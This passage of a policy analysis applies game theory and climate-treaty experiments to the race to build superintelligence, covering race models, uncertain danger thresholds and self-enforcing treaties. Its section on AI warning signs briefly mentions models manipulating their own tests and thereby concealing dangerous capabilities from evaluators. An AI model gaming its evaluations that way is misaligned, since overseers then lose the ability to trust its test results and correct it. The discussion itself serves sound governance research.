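| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information both generally raise the risk here. But when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be an able team that did not need to skimp on safety. When enmity is low and ability matters little, teams that know everyone's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

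A crowded race is also dangerous because it is more likely to include a team that never takes precautions, and in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), such a team wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

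The result about information complicates the case for having states inspect one another's AI projects, since inspectors might reveal that a race is close. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and *Triple Risk* adds that it makes public debate about the dangers harder. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a state had stopped work without disclosing how far it had got.

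In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. This is an important limitation, because human extinction is plainly worse than losing, even for a government that cares only about its own country.

### Four strategic worlds

In May 2026 Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed that limit. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, with four variables:

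- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control of ASI (C) falls on both states. They measure it against a safe win worth 1, and it can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build ASI. In the formulas it sets how much luck decides the winner.

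In the model, a state that pauses is completely safe if it wins, while one that races is safe with probability s = 0.85. The team based the 15% risk on its own reading of surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

These variables produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because each fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard cuts corners to overtake it.

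For two equally capable states the formulas simplify. Racing is dominant when C is below C₁, pausing is dominant when C is above C₂, and trust decides in between:

C₁ = W(1 − exp(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

C₂ = sW(exp(B) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1

Here B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much a state improves its chances by cutting corners.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Racing dominant (Preemption) | Trust decides | Pausing dominant (Safe Harmony) |
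|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |

A smaller prize and a more uncertain race both make pausing easier. A capability gap makes a joint pause harder in one respect. When W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. This outcome is called Subversion, and greater trust between the states would not change it.

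Roussel and colleagues call their cautious option a moratorium, but in their formulas a state that pauses keeps developing ASI with full precautions. Against an equally capable racer, a pausing state still wins 18% of the time when σ = 0.1. This chance of building ASI first and preventing the catastrophe is the only reason to pause when the rival is racing. If pausing meant stopping development, the chance would disappear, and so would Safe Harmony between equally capable states.

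The paper acknowledges other simplifications in its model. The states choose once and cannot raise safety while continuing at a slower pace. The model also treats each country as a single actor, though an American president facing an election every four years may prefer quick results to the nation's long-term interest.

### Is the race a matter of trust?

People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this view, then argue that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

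*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) are also reasons to avoid one. These assumptions are that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If they are true, a rival that saw itself losing might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. Rival states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each will race only if it expects the other to.

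They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint gives each state 10 and a race gives each 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on compliance could be far from perfect. (How soon a state must discover a secret violation is a harder question.)

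Mistrust can still keep states racing. In one hypothetical example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of ASI if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if it holds back. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as at least as bad as loss of control, they will go ahead.

The weakness of the argument is that its conclusion is built into the payoffs it assumes. A government that felt confident of controlling ASI would rank winning alone above mutual restraint, and the race would again be a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the level of risk at which this changes. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, and a pause leaves things as they are, the race becomes a coordination game once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is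 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates the model in a few formulas. The technology is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. The leader pays a cost I to develop it and leaves a share S of the value to the follower. If it is unsafe, both lose D. The two payoffs are:

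Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is the same whether a company leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 1.47 with I = 1, S = 0.1 and π = 0.85. But the leader can expect a net gain only if V exceeds a higher threshold, which is 3.27 when D is 10 and 20.9 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.47 and the higher threshold the suicide region, where rivals race although each expects to lose by it.

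Tan's disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is smaller than it seems. The size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out in Tan's analysis because Tan compares leading with following, and somebody deploys the technology in either case. D matters again once states can realistically choose a joint pause. A larger catastrophe makes a pause more attractive to states that trust each other, but it does much less to stop a race that both sides already expect.

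Dasdan argues that coordinating on AI is harder than coordinating on earlier problems. Five conditions make what he calls a structural tragedy: many independent actors, choices that harm others, a dominant incentive to defect, an outcome everyone likes less than mutual restraint, and barriers to enforcement. He rates each condition as 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and takes the geometric mean. Climate change scores 1,000 and transformative AI scores 3,981. AI scores higher because he thinks that falling behind could be permanent and that software is too easy to copy and conceal for anyone to enforce limits.

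Dasdan assigns the ratings himself, and even on his numbers AI is only about four times as hard as climate change, though his summary claims it is "orders-of-magnitude" harder. He gives today's AI competition about 1,000, the same as climate change. His argument also requires racing to be a state's best choice whatever others do, yet he says the danger may make the expected value of winning negative even for the winner. If that is true of a state racing alone, it would do better to join a pause, so racing would not always be the best choice. He could reply that a lone racer has time to be careful. His dispute with Katzke and Futerman depends on whether racing is better than mutual restraint for a state that expects its rival to hold back.

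### What leaders believe

Whether states and companies keep racing depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be and how likely they think it is. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that countries are likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived harm is greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that adding existential risks to the game-theory model could create conditions for cooperation.

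Leaders perceive the risks differently, although Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same ones. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". In the two-state example, a government that put each racer's risk at 5% instead of 15% would race unless a catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as the prize was good.

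Disagreement about C can prevent a pause that one side wants. If one state puts C at 1, it will race. A rival that puts C at 2.5 would have paused with a trustworthy partner, but now does better by racing too. A rival that puts C at 4 would pause anyway, and would then bear the danger with no chance of the prize. Persuading the less worried government may therefore do more good than reassuring the more worried one.

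Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and they cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. These show growing concern, but a government sacrifices far less by creating an institute than by giving up a lead in AI.

One experiment suggests that greater danger may not make people more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 172 pairs of people in a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option.

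The best predictor of a player's unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings come from analyses done after the planned tests had failed, so they are suggestive at best. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests rivalry but not shared danger. The results are still consistent with the view that people in a race pay more attention to their opponent than to the odds of a setback.

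### The benefits that restraint gives up

Another difference from climate change is that the benefits of more capable AI have no substitute. A government that closes a coal plant can offer voters the same electricity from another source, and cheaper solar power has made this easier. But if it stops a more capable AI system, it has nothing to offer in place of the medicines, scientific advances or profits that the system might have produced. Dasdan lists the lack of substitutes among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

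Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Leaders could also benefit personally. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that fast progress could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed that might accept a risk that the country would refuse.

In the two-state example, each state got 0.5 from a joint pause, as if they would share the prize later. If pausing meant giving up the prize for good, a joint pause would be worth 0, and a state would gain by racing against a paused rival whenever C was below 5.67, rather than only below 2.33. For values of C between 2.83 and 5.67, each state would then want to race only if the other paused, as in a game of chicken.

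This difficulty is smaller if restraint covers only superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because armies and ordinary businesses will use much the same systems, but they think states could identify superintelligence projects by their enormous data centres. Much of the 2023 estimate might come from less advanced systems, which such an agreement would not restrict. Voters may also accept the distinction. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the companies closest to superintelligence would reach it by improving the models they already sell, so a limit on superintelligence would at some point delay their commercial models too.

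## Uncertainty about where the danger lies

In the two-state example, each racer had a fixed 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Some dangers begin at a threshold instead, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet starts to collapse or the level of capability at which an AI system could escape human control. Whether countries stay on the safe side of a threshold depends heavily on how well they know where it is.

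### How a known threshold changes the game

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, concluded that fear of a climate catastrophe could make up for the weak enforcement of climate treaties under two conditions. Countries must know exactly where the catastrophe begins, and the catastrophe must cost them far more than the emission cuts needed to avoid it.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten identical countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $1 billion per unit. If they cut fewer than 100 units in total, the climate crosses a threshold and every country loses $15 billion. Suppose nine countries cut 10 units each. The tenth can pay $10 billion to cut 10 units, or do less and lose $15 billion, so it does its share. If it expected the others to do nothing, it would do nothing too, because cutting all 100 units alone would cost it $100 billion. In this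 coordination game, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", so a treaty only has to assure each country that the others will act.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 80 and 120 units, with every value equally likely, the countries must cut 120 units, or 12 each, to be safe. This is still worthwhile, since $12 billion is less than $15 billion. But a country that cuts one unit fewer saves $1 billion and raises the risk of catastrophe by only one-fortieth, which costs it $375 million on average. The same is true of each further unit. If every country reasons this way, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none of them cuts anything and each loses $15 billion.

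| Where the threshold could be | Added risk if one country cuts one unit fewer | Expected loss to that country | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 units | 100 percentage points | $15 billion | $1 billion |
| 95 to 105 units | 10 points | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 80 to 120 units | 2.5 points | $0.375 billion | $1 billion |

The threshold is a range 15 units wide, at which the expected loss equals the saving. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe does not have this effect on a government that cares only about the average loss. If the catastrophe were equally likely to cost each country $5 billion or $25 billion, the average would still be $15 billion.

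Uncertainty about the threshold prevents cooperation only when it is large relative to the stakes. If the catastrophe cost each country $50 billion, countries could sustain the full cuts even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 80 to 120 units. In the extreme case, which Barrett takes from Weitzman's work, people set no limit on the value of what they might lose, and each country does all it can regardless of what the others do.

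Countries can also fail to cooperate when they know where the threshold is. Cutting emissions slows gradual warming as well as preventing a catastrophe, and in Barrett's model this makes leaving a treaty more tempting, because a country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. In one example with 20 countries, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile if each country would otherwise lose at least 50, but countries will avoid it without further enforcement only if each would otherwise lose at least 420.5. Between those figures, they face a prisoner's dilemma even though they know the threshold.

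### Tests with groups of students

Barrett started from an experiment that Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each member of a six-person group received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the total reached €120, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise they had a 90% chance of losing it all. Each player would have kept €20 if everyone had given €2 a round, but only €4 on average if no one had given anything. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the players could not communicate, let alone negotiate a treaty.

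In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) reported experiments in which players could communicate. Fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, and uncertainty about the impact of crossing it did little to reduce cooperation. When players did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. The researchers saw this as an explanation for why governments agree on a goal meant to avert catastrophe and then act as if they were blind to the risk.

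Barrett and Dannenberg next asked how much uncertainty about a tipping point is too much for people to cooperate. For *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

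The average threshold was 150 chips in every version of the game. An expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and returned €0.05, so in theory the dividing line is a range of 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Results for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
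| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Nine had no chance of avoiding it, and one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure. The last column shows that trust also depended on the threshold. Students from the same university, who could make the same kinds of promise, mostly kept their promises when doing so was in their interest and mostly broke them when the range was widest.

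*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), a companion paper, adds a comparison with a game that had no threshold. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, players proposed an average group total of 152 and contributed 151. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they proposed 166, pledged about 160 and gave 77. With no threshold they gave 49. Knowing that a danger existed therefore raised contributions by more than half, but not by enough to avoid it. The two 2014 papers report the same success rates and the same percentages of kept pledges for the known threshold and for the widest range, so they seem to describe the same groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

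In these games the players at least knew the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) also tested unknown odds in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They had 180 students play a game much like Milinski's. To set the odds in one version, a student in another room distributed 52 balls among 13 possible thresholds without knowing what the balls were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds until the game was over. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and cooperation suffered most when even the odds were unknown. Groups coped better when members made early and credible commitments.

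### Can an early warning restore cooperation?

If doubt about the threshold is the obstacle, better science might remove it. Some climate researchers look for early-warning signals that a natural system may be close to tipping, such as slower recovery from disturbances. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning would help if it arrived halfway through the game. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played in groups of six. Each had $40 to spend over ten rounds, and members of groups that fell short lost 90% of what they had left.

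| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 after five rounds | $109.40 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 after five rounds | $124.20 | 61% |

The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, but its effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant. The vague warning had no significant effect on either. Even after the precise warning, only two of ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although splitting it equally would have cost each player just $2 more than splitting $120.

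The 42% is mostly not the result of failed cooperation. Because the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, complete safety would have cost the players all their money. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, a perfectly united group would have given $106.67 and accepted a 44% chance of success. Actual groups came close to that, giving about nine times the $11.42 predicted for selfish players. The same is true of the game in which Dannenberg and colleagues told players the odds. The Magdeburg poker-chip game is better evidence that doubt causes free riding, because a united group would have bought 200 chips and real groups bought 77. Groups given the vague warning also fell short of the $156 that a united group would have given.

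Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warning signals can also fail to appear, raise false alarms, or arrive when little can be done except adapt. The surest way to locate a threshold is to approach it. Barrett told Climate Central, an American climate research and news organisation, that uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero to transform the negotiations, and that it will never fall that far.

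### How far the experiments apply

Participants in the Australian study received about $20 each, including a $10 attendance fee, and most of the studies had only ten groups in each version. But the general finding comes from more than one laboratory. Mantilla's systematic review of the experiments, *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas*, found that environmental uncertainty made outcomes less efficient in most settings.

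Governments differ from students in ways that could change the results in either direction. They have more to lose and more time to bargain, but they answer to voters and industries that may not believe in the threshold. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, a report of a related experiment, cautions that because the stakes were low and the groups small, the size of such effects is a poor guide to their size in the real world, although their direction should be the same. It also notes that one person's choice matters much more in a small group than in most global problems.

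That last caution applies less to AI, because only a few companies and states work at the frontier. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters such as China and the United States, whose cuts may be necessary to avoid a threshold. However, none of the threshold games rewards players for getting ahead of one another, so restraint may be harder in AI than the games suggest.

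### AI has no agreed scale

The students could count their chips, and in some versions they knew how many they needed. Climate negotiators at least agree on temperature as a measure of progress, although nobody knows where the major thresholds lie. A well-known estimate cited by Barrett and Dannenberg puts the tipping point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, and the concentration was already about 400 when they wrote.

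People do not agree on how to measure the danger from AI or on what level is dangerous. The closest equivalent to temperature is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how regulators have used it as a proxy for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while a former US executive order required companies to report models above 10²⁶, a threshold ten times higher. Even if regulators agreed on a threshold, it would be based on what went into a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

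A single number would also hide differences between dangers. A model might be very good at breaking into computer networks but of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen. Nobody has a reliable probability distribution for where any of these dangers begins, so the version of the game with unknown odds is the closest laboratory match.

A known threshold would in one respect help more with AI than with climate change, because a single developer might be able to cross it alone. Suppose AI capability did have a scale, each step along it was worth $1 billion to a developer, and crossing the threshold would cost that developer $15 billion. If everyone knew the threshold was at step 60, every developer would stop at step 59 whatever its rivals did, and no treaty would be necessary.

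If the line could be at any step from 41 to 80, step 41 would add a risk of only 2.5% and the developer would take it. Each safe step would narrow the remaining range and so raise the risk of the next, but the developer would have no reason to stop before step 65. By then it would have run a 62.5% risk of disaster, even without a rival. A rival would make this worse by adding the prize for being first to the value of each step. A larger potential loss would make the developer stop sooner, and if it expected to lose $100 billion in a disaster, it would stop at step 40.

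*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the size of the disaster does not deter companies from racing to build AI. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. An AI company that waits gains no such safety if its rival goes ahead. But the rival goes ahead only because it is uncertain where the danger lies and thinks it may escape disaster. If all developers knew that the next step would be fatal, none would take it.

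### Can people draw the missing line?

Several leading AI companies have tried to define dangerous levels of capability in advance. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the company is supposed to strengthen its security or limit the model's use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that such policies would suit China as well, because its government already calls for early warning of risks and for safeguards that increase with the danger.

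Most of the thresholds are qualitative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined Anthropic's wording. One threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The assessment found only one threshold that was fairly precise in numbers, a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and the company did not explain how it would measure that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also calls the field's threshold definitions largely qualitative. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a model's help in making a weapon was significant, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to prefer the more lenient reading.

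*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a way to set common thresholds for companies. For misuse, it starts from expected harm and considers how the developer releases the model. The same model could then fall below the threshold as a monitored online service and above it if anyone could download its weights. This makes sense as risk analysis, but it means that crossing the threshold is not a property of the model alone, in the way that temperature is a property of the air. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but notes important uncertainties in the numbers. For biological weapons, data are scarcer, and the paper still lacks expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage. For AI that automates AI research, it suggests a simpler test, an increase in the rate of AI progress.

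Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs to watch for before a dangerous capability arrives. They would slow or stop specified work if the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. The signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, sudden increases in the use of computing power, and more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of AI development, because neither government wants to lose control of dangerous AI systems.

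An agreed line would solve part of the problem. If each state is willing to pause as long as the other does, both will know from the line when to pause. But the line is a weaker deterrent than a known natural threshold, because crossing it need not cause a catastrophe. If negotiators sensibly put it well short of the likely danger, a state that goes one step past it will probably suffer no harm and may gain a lead. Violations must therefore be punished in some other way. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion for climate change, where they want countries to supply the enforcement that an uncertain threshold cannot. Wagman agrees, and asks for checks that make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that states are better off complying.

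The warning signs for AI may also be less reliable than those for climate. A model that successfully manipulates its tests could conceal the other signs, whereas measuring an ice sheet doesn't change how it behaves. And since evaluators can fully test a capability only in a model that already has it, some warnings will come after a model has the dangerous capability.

### The 1.5°C cliff

Climate negotiators have already tried to set a limit on warming without a scientific threshold to base it on. The 1992 climate convention promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not say where danger began. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord referred to a scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C, although according to Hurlstone and colleagues, no scientific view identifies 2°C as the threshold for danger. A year later, in Cancún, governments were already discussing 1.5°C,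 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included both figures.

People nevertheless came to see the lower figure as a sharp threshold. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) calls 1.5°C a threshold beyond which the effects of climate change could worsen rapidly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) justifies using a pass-or-fail game by arguing that the world either limits warming to 1.5°C or fails.

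2024 was the first full year above 1.5°C. One year does not breach the Paris goal, which concerns the long-term average, but it put campaigners on the defensive. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay addressed to people who work on AI safety, a climate campaigner recalls having to explain that all was not lost. Campaigners had described 1.5°C as a cliff, and they hastily switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters. The science had always supported that message, since it points to many thresholds at different temperatures, some of which play out over a decade and others over thousands of years. The campaigner sees the same mistaken focus on a single threshold in arguments about when AGI will arrive and which test will identify it, and recommends preparations that would be useful whichever forecast proves right.

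The campaigner also grants that the target gave people something to hold governments to, and the experiments support keeping a threshold, since groups contributed more when they faced an uncertain one than when they faced none. But it is risky to present a negotiated number as the point of no return. If AI companies or governments declare a capability catastrophic, and a model then reaches it without visible harm, sceptics will treat the next warning as another false alarm. The lack of visible harm would not disprove a more limited claim that reaching the capability raises the risk and requires certain safeguards.

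A series of lines may work better than one. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. The threshold in that game was known, so the result may not hold for AI. But intermediate lines would at least let governments find out whether their rivals respond to a small warning before having to rely on those rivals to respond to a large one.

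## How treaties win and keep members

There is no world government to fine a country for staying out of a treaty or leaving one. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, and Canada joined but later pulled out. To last, a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that its terms make joining and complying each member's best choice. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when many countries share a resource, such a treaty does little better than no treaty at all.

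### Why stable treaties stay small

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Each can cut one unit of emissions at a cost of 3.5 to itself, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. No country will cut alone, because it would pay 3.5 to gain 1. If all 100 cut, each has a net gain of 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

The countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders do nothing.

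| Members | Each member's gain from cutting | Do the members cut? | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Yes | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | Yes | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | Yes | (none left) |

A treaty of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the country that left loses its 0.5.

A fifth country would lose by joining. Outside the treaty, it gets 4 without cutting. If it joins, five countries cut, so it gets 5 but spends 3.5 on its own cut, leaving 1.5. Joining would therefore make it worse off by 2.5, although each of the other 99 countries would be better off by 1. A treaty of 100 fails for the same reason. A member that leaves can expect the other 99 to keep cutting, so it would get 99 instead of 96.5. As a result, only four countries cut, and the other 96 benefit without cutting. The total gain is 386, which is 4% of the 9,650 that full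 cooperation would bring.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, gives a general rule for how many members a stable treaty has. The number is the smallest whole number above the ratio of a cut's cost to its benefit to each country. Here that ratio is 3.5, so the stable number is four. Large treaties are therefore possible mainly where there is little to gain. If a cut cost 98.5, the stable treaty would have 99 members, but full cooperation would give each country only 1.5. In *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998), full cooperation can be sustained among 200 countries on some problems but not among even three on others.

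Later models are hardly more optimistic. According to the review in Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, the early ones typically produced treaties of two or three countries, and a common choice of cost and benefit functions allows no more than four. Models in which countries differ can produce larger treaties, but the extra members tend to be countries that suffer little from pollution and cut their emissions little, so total emissions barely fall.

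These results depend on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. Another branch of the theory assumes that one departure destroys the treaty. All 100 countries would then stay, since leaving would reduce a member's gain from 96.5 to nothing. But the threat is hard to believe, because the remaining 99 would each give up 95.5 to punish one country for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues show that charging countries for leaving can produce a larger stable treaty, although someone would have to collect the charge.

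The outlook is much better with only two countries. If a country loses 1.5 by restraining itself and its restraint gives each country 1, the stable treaty includes both. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea of a self-enforcing treaty to two leading AI powers that might pause together. In its model, a voluntary pause can hold if the burden of monitoring closely enough to discourage cheating does not exceed the value of the pause for either country, though a race also remains possible. The emissions example has no such monitoring condition, because a country that learns late of another's departure has lost very little.

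### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known exception to Barrett's pessimism is the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics, because they were cheap, stable, nontoxic and nonflammable.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them a threat to the ozone layer. CFCs survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it, and can then react again, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists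 reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had resisted regulation in the 1970s and largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules began to seem less likely. Few customers would pay more for a replacement while CFCs remained cheap and legal. In 1986 the company supported international limits and suggested that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after the treaty was signed and a scientific panel had confirmed the damage to the ozone layer, it promised to stop making CFCs.

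The American government had good reason to act whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency published these estimates:

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US cuts CFCs alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| All parties to the treaty cut | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency had to put a dollar value on deaths many decades ahead, so the exact figures mean little, but the United States expected to gain about 65 times what it spent even if it acted alone. In the example with 100 countries, a cut cost the country that made it 3.5 times what that country gained from it.

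*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* records that 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. It limited consumption as well as production, so a member could not comply by closing its factories and importing the chemicals. It also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them, so a country outside the treaty would lose its CFC suppliers and refrigerator customers in member countries.

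A version of Barrett's model in the Bochum slides shows how such a ban changes the decision to join. In the example with 100 countries, suppose that members stop trading with outsiders and that both sides lose 0.25 for each broken trading link.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Gain from joining | Gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −27.25 | 0 |
| 54 | 40.25 | 40.50 |
| 55 | 41.50 | 41.25 |
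| 99 | 96.50 | 74.25 |

Once 55 countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too, and nobody wants to leave. Below that number, the treaty collapses. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which the difficulty is getting enough countries to join at the start. Montreal's negotiators dealt with this by having the treaty take effect only after 11 countries with at least two-thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it.

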